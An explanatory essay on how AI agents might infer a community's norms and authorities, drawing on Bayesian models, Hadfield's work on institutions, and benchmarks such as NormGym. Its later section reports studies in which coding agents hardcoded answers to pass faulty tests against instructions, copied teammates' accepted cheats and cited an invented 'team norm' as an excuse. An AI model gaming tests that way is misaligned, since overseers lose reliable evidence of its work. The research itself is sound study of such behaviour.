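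The agents in these experiments don't punish each other. They comply because their designers made them want to. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend this choice on the grounds that designers can often do this with machines. But without seeing how others react to violations, the newcomer can't distinguish a norm from a custom, such as sitting on the sunny side of the common room. The researchers suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

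### What the newcomer knows in advance

A newcomer can believe only in rules on its list. Suppose the real norm were that nobody takes an apple while its owner is watching. None of the 68 rules mentions watching, so the newcomer would come to believe in private property or in no rule at all, depending on how often the owners were nearby. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* suggests that most social behaviour follows norms that people can't easily put into words. If so, even a long list of explicit rules would leave out much of what a newcomer needs.

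*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) offers a way to avoid writing the list of candidate norms by hand. A language model takes a record of someone's actions and writes short Python programs that could explain them. Bayesian inference then weights each program by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the actions so far, and the method combines the predictions of the most likely programs. These programs describe what an individual will do, so the method would need to be adapted to describe what a group permits. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had already proposed using language models to generate candidate norms.

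A longer list needs a lower starting probability for each rule, or the newcomer will believe in hundreds of rules before it has seen anything. Lowering the starting probability of the norm about other people's apples from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 would only raise the number of abstentions needed to pass 0.95 from ten to 19. The greater danger is that a longer list contains more rules that people obey by accident.

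The newcomer also sees everything everyone does. A care robot would miss whatever happened while it was charging. Missing events at random would only slow its learning. But people tend to break rules when they think nobody is looking, so the robot would see too few violations and overestimate how strictly people keep the rules.

Finally, the newcomer needs to know what the others want, since otherwise it can't tell whether they avoid something because it's forbidden or because they don't want it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate preferences and prohibitions together. They simulated travellers who cross a small grid from corner to corner. Half like walking on grass, half prefer rocks, and none can enter the water. From 20 unlabelled routes, the method infers which type of traveller probably took each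 one and what each type likes. It then looks for squares that, if forbidden, would make the routes of both types more likely.

The method found the water, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to go there. The water was impassable, so the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish a prohibition from a physical barrier. Shah and colleagues also assume that all travellers face the same prohibitions, though they let their preferences differ.

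### A community with two norms

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposed that people intuitively think of norms as influences on behaviour that everyone in a social setting shares, while desires differ from person to person. Assuming that norms are shared makes learning them fast, because ten abstentions by ten different people count as much as ten by one person. It also causes the method to fail when a community is divided.

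Suppose the day shift at the care home pushes trolleys on the left of the corridor and the night shift pushes them on the right. A robot considers the rule "keep left", again with a 0.95 chance of seeing compliance if the rule exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each trip on the left multiplies the odds by 1.9 and each trip on the right multiplies them by 0.1. After five of each, the probability of the rule is about 1 in 77,000, and so is the probability of "keep right". The robot concludes that there is no rule, although each shift follows one. If it had seen ten day-shift trips first, it would have been 97% sure of "keep left", and three night-shift trips would then have reduced that to 3%.

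If only some members hold a norm, what a newcomer infers depends on how many of them do. Suppose some agents leave others' apples alone 95% of the time, and the rest, who regard all apples as common property, do so half the time. If more than about 63% of the agents respect property, a newcomer who sees enough of everyone becomes almost certain that the norm applies to the whole community. If fewer do, it becomes almost certain that there is no norm. It never concludes that the community is divided, and watching for longer makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

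*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026), a study of how commuters learn, describes the same problem. The pooled estimate is 1/2 whether everyone does something half the time or half the people always do it and the rest never do. The apple game's definition of a norm has a similar problem because it averages compliance over all agents and steps. If it tolerated violations 5% of the time, it would treat a community of 20 in which one member ignores the norm completely the same as one in which everyone slips occasionally.

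Roles can solve the problem if the division is visible and the designer anticipated it. If the night shift wore different uniforms and the list included "if you wear a night uniform, keep right", the robot would learn both rules easily. But many divisions, such as those between families or between old and new residents, aren't marked by anything visible. Alcaraz's thesis compares norm-identification methods on whether they can distinguish personal norms from group norms and whether they can detect sub-communities. It lists no answer to either question for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method, and only about a quarter of the methods it reviews address sub-communities.

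Another remedy is to keep a separate tally for each person. Someone who made nine trips on the left and one on the right is 32 times more likely to be following "keep left" than no rule. But the robot would then need about ten observations of each member instead of ten in total. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* uses a hierarchical model as a compromise, assuming that individuals differ but estimating the distribution of those differences from everyone's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that sorts unlabelled recordings by the kind of person who probably made them, then infers separate prohibitions for each kind. Combining either approach with readable rules seems the most promising way to improve on Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method.

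An agent can also infer too many separate rules by mistaking one person's habit for a norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that language models joining a group copied individual members' quirks along with the norm that the group enforced.

People also have to infer whether a rule applies to one group or to everyone, and they seem to lean towards assuming that it is shared. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed adults and children violations of an unfamiliar rule in one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whether the rule applied to that group alone or to others as well. Adults and older children took account of the statistical evidence, but participants inferred rules for everyone more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. Assuming that a rule is shared is a sensible starting point for a newcomer who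 has seen little, as long as it can give up the assumption later. A robot that discovered the two shifts' rules would know which side of the corridor to take by day and by night, but it would still not know whose rule applies at the handover, when both shifts are there.

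## Learning which authority a group follows

When the day and night shifts share a corridor at handover, the senior carer present may decide which side the trolleys go on, or the home's manager may, or nobody in particular. The carers also answer to other authorities, since each belongs to a household, a faith and a state as well as a workplace. One carer's faith may forbid her to work on a holy day, while the manager sets the rota and employment law limits what the manager can ask of her. A robot that works with the carers needs to learn which authority they follow on which matters.

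The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give an American example in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The U.S. Constitution lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but the group may not physically abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. The group decides what counts as immodest, and the state decides how far the group's authority extends.

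### How people come to punish the same things

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same behaviours, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people obey. They focus mainly on third-party punishment, in which people punish behaviour that did them no harm, for example by criticising or refusing to do business with the offender. A classification institution coordinates this punishment by designating which behaviours are punishable. It may be implicit, like talk among colleagues after somebody leaves the milk out, or formal, like a council of elders or a court.

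The model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose two care homes buy bread from the same bakery. The bakery gains 5 points in any week when it delivers yesterday's loaves, and loses 3 points for each home that cancels its order for a week, so one home can't deter it but two can. The homes can't confer, and they disagree about what a bad delivery is. One wants fresh bread, while the other makes toast and cares more about punctuality. Each has to guess whether the other will join a boycott.

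A bakers' guild could solve this by declaring which deliveries are unacceptable. If each home has a 90% chance of reading the guild's rules correctly and boycotting when it should, the bakery expects to lose 5.4 points by cheating, so it delivers fresh bread. At 80%, it expects to lose only 4.8, so it cheats. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an order can tolerate little ambiguity, because each party must be confident about both the rule and what the others will conclude.

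The homes also need a reason to join a boycott. Suppose a home loses 4 points from a week without bread, and the guild's rules save it 0.5 points a week as long as the bakery fears a boycott. The home then makes up its loss in eight weeks. If the rules cover few of the things this home cares about and save it only 0.1 points a week, that takes 40 weeks, and the guild may have changed the rules by then. Hadfield and Weingast use this kind of reasoning to derive a list of "legal attributes" that an institution needs for people to enforce its decisions voluntarily.

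| Attribute | In the bakery example |
|---|---|
| Universality | The rules protect both homes, since neither can deter the bakery alone |
| Publicity | The homes and the bakery can all look up the rules |
| Clarity and a single answer | Somebody has the last word on doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland |
| Stability | This month's rules will still apply next month |
| Prospectivity and congruence | The guild announces its rules beforehand and decides cases by them |
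| Generality | The homes can work out how the rules apply to a new kind of delivery |
| Neutral, impersonal reasoning | The verdict doesn't depend on who owns the bakery or who judges the case |
| Public reasoning and open process | A home with an unusual complaint can argue its case and hear the reasons for the decision |

Legal philosophers usually defend these attributes on moral grounds. In this model, they come from the practical problem of getting people to punish together, and nobody cares about fairness for its own sake. The model is theoretical and involves three imaginary traders, and Hadfield and Weingast say they don't yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

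### The chieftains of Skymeadow

In the 2024 experiment *Normative Modules*, Atrisha Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues tested whether an agent built on GPT-4 could discover which authority its neighbours followed. They placed it in a simulated farming village called Skymeadow and told it to "be a good citizen". Villagers could harvest up to five crops, and the researchers told the agent that the community did better when everyone picked the same one. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announced which crop to pick. The other villagers followed fixed rules about what to harvest and criticised anyone who picked something else.

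The "normative module" is an addition to the agent that makes it consider, before it acts, whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. The agent then gives more weight to the chieftains whose verdicts match the community's. It uses the Weighted Majority Algorithm, whose standard version gives every adviser a weight of 1 and halves an adviser's weight each time that adviser is wrong. Suppose a chieftain named Ophilia calls for apples and two others call for bananas. At first the two outvote her. After the community has criticised people twice for picking bananas, the two have a combined weight of 0.5 against Ophilia's 1, and the agent picks apples.

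The first experiment had a single chieftain, whom the neighbours ignored. They picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed her. With only one neighbour, the agent with the module wrongly followed the chieftain, more often when there were more kinds of fruit. With five neighbours, it almost completely stopped following her. An agent without the module kept picking a high proportion of the chieftain's apples, even though nobody else picked them and the neighbours complained.

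The researchers consider the mistake with one neighbour reasonable, because the village then consists of only the agent, the chieftain and that neighbour. But the neighbour was harvesting and criticising while the chieftain only made announcements, so the agent already had some reason to side with the neighbour. The agent without the module made a worse mistake by trusting the chieftain's title. In a care home, it might keep obeying a notice from a manager who left last year.

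The second experiment had several chieftains, and all the neighbours followed the same one. The agent with the module picked the right crop at least 90% of the time in every version. The agent without the module often failed to settle on that crop, especially when few neighbours could criticise it. The researchers ran each version only three times and measured the agent's choices after those choices had settled, which took 4 to 8 steps. The 90% figure is therefore rough, but the difference between the agents is large enough to take seriously.

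The villagers' conversations were a poor guide to who had authority. In one sample log, the learning agent tells its neighbours to remember the elders' teaching about varied harvests, although elders have no part in the game and the only announcements in the log come from Ophilia. The villagers also repeatedly express surprise that so many people are obeying her, even when at most one of the four picks her apples.

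*Altared Environments* tests a visible authority on 16 reinforcement learning agents in a version of the berry-planting game. A square in the middle of the field, called the altar, shows the approved colour, and agents that step on it remember what it shows. An agent gains 10 points for zapping an agent that isn't red and loses 10 for zapping a red one. A second version has the same point rules but no altar, and in a third the agents can zap each other without gaining or losing points.

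The agents in the third version never agreed on a colour. In the other two versions, one colour came to fill more than 95% of the field, but the agents with the altar earned more. They also kept punishing free-riders, while the agents without it mostly stopped zapping. However, the altar showed red throughout these runs, so the agents didn't need to learn to read it, and it is unclear why a sign that never changed would help. A better test would turn the altar green after training and see whether the agents followed it.

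The designers also gave the altar its authority, by rewarding agents for punishing in line with it. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) says that human institutions get their authority differently. A group of elders or a supreme court has authority only because everyone knows that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish.

### Several authorities at once

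Skymeadow had one authority and one decision to make. But in a care home, the head nurse might decide about medicines and the manager about visiting hours. Suppose both give opinions on everything and always disagree. After ten decisions about medicines and ten about visits, a robot that keeps a single weight for each person will have halved both weights ten times and will be unable to tell whom to follow. With separate weights for each subject, it would favour the nurse on medicines by 1,024 to 1 and the manager on visits by the same margin.

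Separate weights help only if the robot sorts decisions into the right categories. With three authorities and ten kinds of decision, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to assign an authority to each kind. The robot learns which assignment is correct only when the authorities disagree, which may not happen often in a well-run home.

Some authorities can settle new questions but can't change established norms. *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana* (Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi, 2024) studies how the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya, change their rules as conditions change. Related fieldwork, which the Knight First Amendment Institute agenda cites, found that Turkana elders can classify a new situation but have little or no power to change long-standing norms. A robot that saw the elders decide several new cases might wrongly infer that they could abolish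 an old custom.

Rank is easy to confuse with authority. In the earlier example, the head nurse could walk past the television during the news and carers could not. That privilege shows only what others let her do. She has authority if carers reprimand a trainee for doing something because she has ruled against it. A good time to observe authority is after an appeal. If the manager overrules the nurse and the carers start enforcing the manager's version, the manager has more authority on that question. If they keep enforcing the nurse's ruling, she has more authority on it than the organisation chart suggests.

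There may also be no single highest authority. Hadfield and Weingast reject the idea, which they attribute to Max Weber and Joseph Raz, that a legal order must be supreme within its territory. Medieval merchants belonged to guilds and attended trade fairs that had their own rules. There may similarly be no settled answer to whether the carer's faith or her employer comes first, and she may have to make a different compromise each time they conflict.

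### Values that go out of date

Developers often align a language model by training it on people's judgements about its answers or on written principles. Hadfield objects that this teaches the model the norms of one moment, when norms keep changing. Her example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. A model that had learned in 2019 that a masked customer in a bank is a bad sign would have been wrong within months, and a model that learned the pandemic rules would have been wrong later.

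A second problem is that no set of instructions would cover everything, even if norms never changed. Hadfield describes a worker who gets a dollar for each box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because they can imagine what their employer, a court or their neighbours would think. In the Knight First Amendment Institute agenda, Hadfield and her co-authors add that the law is also incomplete, and has to be in order to be general. Communities therefore need institutions that can decide new cases.

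This is a convincing argument against relying only on fixed values, but a weaker one against having any, because an agent with none would have to adopt whatever rules it found. Hadfield and her co-authors consider existing methods worth pursuing but insufficient for an agent that acts on its own for days.

They illustrate this with an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. In one case, a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. In another, a supplier's salesperson sends emails insulting a racial group. One community might want the agent to avoid that supplier, while another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. The agent can't work out the answer from a general commitment to democracy, because both communities share it.

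The researchers want to build digital institutions that such an agent could consult, some of which would extend existing ones. Certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour, and revoke the certificate if it stops meeting them. Reputation networks like those on shopping sites could record how agents behave over time.

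Their main proposal is a new body called a Model Specification Institution. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document setting out what is acceptable, and the institution would turn it into examples for training agents. It would also answer questions while an agent was working, by asking a jury or predicting its verdict, and would regularly check its predictions against real verdicts. The researchers want democratic procedures to determine who takes part, unlike in today's consultations, where AI companies choose the participants.

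A retailers' association could run one of these institutions for members who want to resist political pressure, while a state could run another to say whether a court order is valid. An agent could then consult several digital authorities, but it would still have to learn which one governs a given decision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that such systems are also harder to adopt across organisations than within one, because different parties may use incompatible protocols.

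Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, would start from the law, treating it as both a coach that offers AI solutions to copy and an umpire that penalises mistakes. That gives an agent a definite authority to follow, but the law leaves a great deal to smaller groups, and few statutes would settle matters such as which side of the corridor a trolley should go on.

Hadfield and her co-authors also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Otherwise, they argue, people who do business mainly with machines will have less reason to behave well. The evidence so far suggests this would be risky. In groups of people, letting members pay to punish each other raises contributions to a shared fund. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the same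 option lowered contributions in four of the nine language models where a comparison was possible, and that contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the agents that contributed more were punished more. Larger models may do better, but *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to reason chose a group without enforcement and exploited the others in it. In a more encouraging experiment that *PAVE* describes, simulated groups that elected a leader survived longer and were better off than groups without one.

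### Respect and fear

Even an agent that knows exactly whom a group obeys may not know whom its members think they should obey. Suppose the manager tells carers to write down every visitor's name, which costs them 2 points of effort. Amina thinks the manager is entitled to ask, and this is worth 3 points to her. Tom doesn't, but he sees a 50% chance of a reprimand that would cost him 6 points. If

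net motive = respect + (chance of punishment × its cost) − effort

then both have a net motive of 1. If the odds of obeying grow exponentially with this motive, as in the earlier examples, both obey about 73% of the time.

If the manager goes on holiday and the chance of a reprimand falls to 10%, Tom's net motive drops to −1.4 and he obeys about 20% of the time, while Amina obeys as often as before. But a robot may never see the chance of a reprimand fall, because the home has cameras or colleagues report one another. People who obey in private may also be acting on old fears, like the simulated agents that avoided a harmless taboo berry when they were alone.

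Watching who punishes whom doesn't settle it either. Hadfield points out that people punish partly because others might punish them if they don't. Tom may report his colleagues to protect himself, and a home staffed by people like him would appear to support the manager strongly. The method in *Normative Modules* would give a feared manager and a respected one the same weight if their announcements predicted criticism equally well. Asking the staff might help, but frightened staff have reason to give the answer the manager wants.

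Hadfield and Weingast cite studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that found people were more likely to obey legal rules they believed treated them fairly. So legitimacy affects behaviour, but the evidence for this depends on knowing what people believe.

The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda separates normative competence, the skill of anticipating and avoiding sanctions, from normative compliance, keeping to the group's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. A robot that reads residents' letters at night without getting caught may be competent without being compliant. The researchers measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of additional punishable actions an agent takes compared with following the group's established pattern, with later actions counting for less.

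They connect this to the philosopher Adam Smith, who thought a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone blames them. The measure captures only part of that idea because it takes the group's own classification as the standard. A robot that perfectly obeyed a tyrant would have a sanction regret of zero, but Smith imagined a fair-minded observer, who might condemn the tyrant's rules.

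### How far the rule of law restrains an authority

Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to support democratic orders, in which the classification institution respects everyone's equal worth and the members can change or replace it. They are not recommending obedience to tyrants. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, relying on ordinary people to enforce decisions also helps guard against tyranny, because the authority has to keep their support and so has reason to publish its rules, apply them neutrally and listen to complaints. Hadfield and Weingast doubt that the rule of law could last if only a state agency with a monopoly on force enforced it.

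So a robot can observe whether the manager announces rules before enforcing them, applies them to their own friends, and ever changes one after a complaint. A manager who does none of these things is more likely to be relying on fear. But a manager who does all of them could still have an unfair rule, and these observations can't settle the moral question of whether the robot ought to obey it.

The protection also covers only people whose help the authority needs, as Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge in a footnote. If a third home bought so little bread that its boycott would cost the bakery almost nothing, the guild could ignore its complaints and the other two homes would still deter the bakery. Care home residents who can no longer speak or move about are in a similar position because they have no cooperation to withdraw, though their families or an inspector may protect them.

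Taking part in enforcement also does not show that people approve of the institution. The buyers in the model can only choose between the proposed rules and no order at all, so they may support rules they consider unjust because having no order would be worse.

AI agents could weaken the protection further by making human help less necessary. Suppose both homes let software order their bread, and the software cancels the order whenever the guild objects to a delivery. The guild could start condemning bakeries that merely undercut its members' prices, and the boycotts would continue until a manager noticed. An audience member at Hadfield's talk worried similarly that institutions might drift away from people once machines did much of the work. Hadfield replied that aligning AI with human institutions doesn't require giving AI a say in them, and suggested that juries of ordinary people should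 judge what AI does. She also conceded that existing institutions have failed to control powerful companies.

Juries would help with the content of the rules, but people would also need to remain able to stop enforcing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda partly addresses this, because its agents are supposed to check whether people still punish what an institution condemns. That works while most of the punishers are human. If most were ordering programs, each would count the others' boycotts as evidence that the homes still supported the guild.

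## Testing language models as newcomers to an unfamiliar community

A robot can follow the right rule or authority only if it notices what people object to. NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests this normative competence in language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without breaking the community's norm in 44.0% of test runs when it had to discover the norm, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm beforehand. Most of the difficulty for this model was therefore in discovering the norm. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of runs without being told the norm.

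### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym takes place on a grid that represents a café, a library or one of eight other public places. The model under test controls a newcomer, who shares the grid with five to nine scripted agents. Everyone wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks their social group. At each step an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has two goals in a fixed order, such as taking a seat and then leaving.

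Each community enforces one of 50 hidden norms. All are silly rules, so a model can't recall them from its training text. Twelve access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by closing the left door to everyone. Eleven procedure norms govern how or when agents may move, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered steps. Sixteen coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, which might zigzag or bend to the left. Eleven allocation norms share out seats, doors or space, often by shirt colour.

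An agent is physically able to break the norm, but if it does, it loses 20 points and a red X that everyone can see appears on it for one step. Each goal is worth 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. Breaking the norm is therefore never worthwhile, unlike in the tea-trolley example, where a low penalty made it worthwhile to keep annoying the residents. A violation here thus suggests that the newcomer didn't know the norm or couldn't apply it.

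The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm either. At each step, the model records its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The researchers then hold that guess constant and run six tests, three in the café and three in a place the newcomer has never seen. The newcomer wears each shirt colour once in each set. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. If the bottom door is forbidden, for example, the newcomer's seat is next to it.

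The main measure, joint success, requires the newcomer to reach both goals without any violations, so it can't score well by standing still. Agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning completed nearly every task in the café when violations and collisions weren't penalized. With penalties, they tended to stand still, waiting on about 55% of steps and never moving in about a fifth of the tests. Their joint success was 8% with one type of neural network and 13% with another.

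### What the models scored

The table gives joint success in the café, in per cent.

| Norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best person on each norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
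| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Opus 5 still scored 51.3% in unfamiliar places, so it had learned more than a safe route through one café. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Newer models exist, including Claude Opus 5.5, but no NormGym scores for them seem to have appeared yet, so these figures for mid-2026 models may already understate what the best models can do.

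The 88.0% for people is based on only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms drawn from 25 of the 50, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). An average person could therefore have done worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues use the figure only to show that people can learn these norms, and it can't support a claim that people are better at learning them.

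Allocation norms were the hardest for Opus 5, and even the best people mastered only four of the six they tried. Seven of the 11 allocation norms depend on social group. Under one, people in orange shirts leave through the left door, those in green through the bottom door and those in blue through the right. A newcomer in orange who gets a red X at the bottom door learns only about orange shirts. To pass all three tests, it also needs the rules for green and blue, and the easiest way to learn them is to watch the others. The same applies to rank, since a robot can't learn what trainees may do from being told off itself. But the published scores cover the allocation family as a whole, so they don't show whether the group norms were harder than others, such as filling the seats from left to right.

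### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each of the newcomers' 70,000 beliefs from 1 (unrelated to the norm) to 7 (the same rule in other words). Thirty people checked a sample and agreed with about 70% of the ratings. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off below the top score, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. Beliefs improved most after a newcomer's own violation, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after others complied.

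In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none received a red X. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a red X itself. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 going unpunished would be about 1 in 80 million.

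The agents' memory may explain some of this. It held the last ten steps and up to five older ones that had ended in a sanction. According to the appendix, the entries noted whether the newcomer had been sanctioned, but the model had to spot sanctions against anyone else in a picture of the scene. That would make its own mistakes easier to learn from. This is a weak explanation for the run with 173 moves, though, because about three of them happened in plain view at every step. Most human participants reported relying either mainly on watching others or equally on that and their own mistakes.

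A care robot with this weakness would have to offend somebody for nearly every rule it learned. It might also learn rules that nobody in the group has. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then invented an exit route and several no-go areas. An invented rule counts against joint success only if it keeps the newcomer from finishing within 100 steps, so a model can score well while believing many invented rules.

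Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. The untrained model's joint success was 0%. The most successful training combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm, and it raised joint success to 13.7% (7 of 51 test runs). Training only on judging left joint success at 0%, even though the share of correct judgements rose from 53% to 80%. This comparison is slightly unfair because only the model trained on both tasks had first studied successful runs by other models. The trained models still hardly changed their beliefs after watching others. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might benefit more.

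The paper lists other limits too. In NormGym the norm never changes, every violation draws an immediate public sanction, and the other agents follow scripts. Residents of a real care home let many violations pass, or complain about them the next day to someone else, so norms would be harder to learn there. But a robot in a care home could also ask questions and use what it already knows about people. NormGym's norms are arbitrary so that agents can't rely on such knowledge.

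### Copying a habit or learning a norm

An agent could obey most of its neighbours' norms by imitating them closely, without having learned any. Imitation can be told apart from learning when the group also has a habit that nobody enforces. Suppose all the carers keep left with the trolley and hum while they push it. One day a carer doesn't hum, and nobody minds. A robot that is learning norms should conclude that humming is optional, while one that only copies will go on humming.

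Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm itself. It did worse on the other two, which were both about forbidden doors. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

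Wynn and colleagues found far more copying in a different setting. A small language model joined two others in discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared a norm about how to write, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, they answered only "No response." A separate model inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. The better the edited messages followed the norm, the more they also copied the members' personal quirks, and many models reproduced the quirks more often than the norm.

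The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting answers to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, according to studies that Wynn and colleagues cite. The models mostly kept copying and didn't have enough room left for both the norm and the answer. With the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

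These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Li and colleagues picked norms that their model had already mastered, while Wynn and colleagues used weaker models. The sanctions also differed, since a red X appears at the moment of the violation, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the group would have objected if a given behaviour had been absent. That requires attention to cases where people depart from a habit and get no reaction. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored such cases 173 times.

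### When a teammate's cheating passes the test

Copying can also lead an agent to break a rule it knows. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments in which language-model agents wrote short programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

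Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

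A teammate's cheat could spread because a label marking it as accepted makes it seem permitted, or because the code shows how to do it. There is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated more when they were told what would be accepted but had no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

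A norm depends on approval and disapproval, so an agent that had learned one should respond to the label, and to some extent these agents did. But the approval came from a program that couldn't distinguish a correct answer from a cheat. Suppose the care home's medicine log marks a dose as complete whether or not a second carer has signed for it. A robot that saw a carer skip the signature and the log mark the dose complete might conclude that the home doesn't object, when it would know only that the software doesn't check for a signature.

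Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similar problems to 420 teams of three agents. A scripted fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing. On average, what the scripted member said mattered much less than Vaid's record. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the confession, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% after silence.

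The averages combine models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 98.3% of the time after the confession but only 45.0% after the honest message. Two Claude models never cheated, though more than nine in ten of their agents read the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the messages, because it had usually written the forbidden code before the fourth member spoke. The effect may also have been smaller because nothing in the confession suggested that anyone had accepted the cheat.

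Some of the cheating agents described their cheating as a norm. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning to write the expected answer into the code. Its only evidence was one message from one teammate, and it had written instructions to follow the specification. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice after the confession and 3.4% after silence. Inventing this norm is the same mistake as imagining no-go areas in NormGym, except that this invented rule excused cheating.

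Neither experiment produced a norm by the standard Anagnou and Salge propose, because the cheating didn't depend on members rewarding or punishing one another. Vaid's agents could see and sometimes warn each other, but only the automatic check, or in one experiment the AI reviewer, evaluated their work. The cheating also persisted more in some settings than in others. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents without acceptance labels, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2%. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

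### Communities made up partly of AI agents

AI agents can also form their own conventions. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names for an object. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, yet all 24 settled on a single name, which varied between runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a committed minority of such agents can overturn an established convention. A company that supplied a few identical robots to a care home might therefore change how all the home's machines behave, without anyone there deciding that they should.

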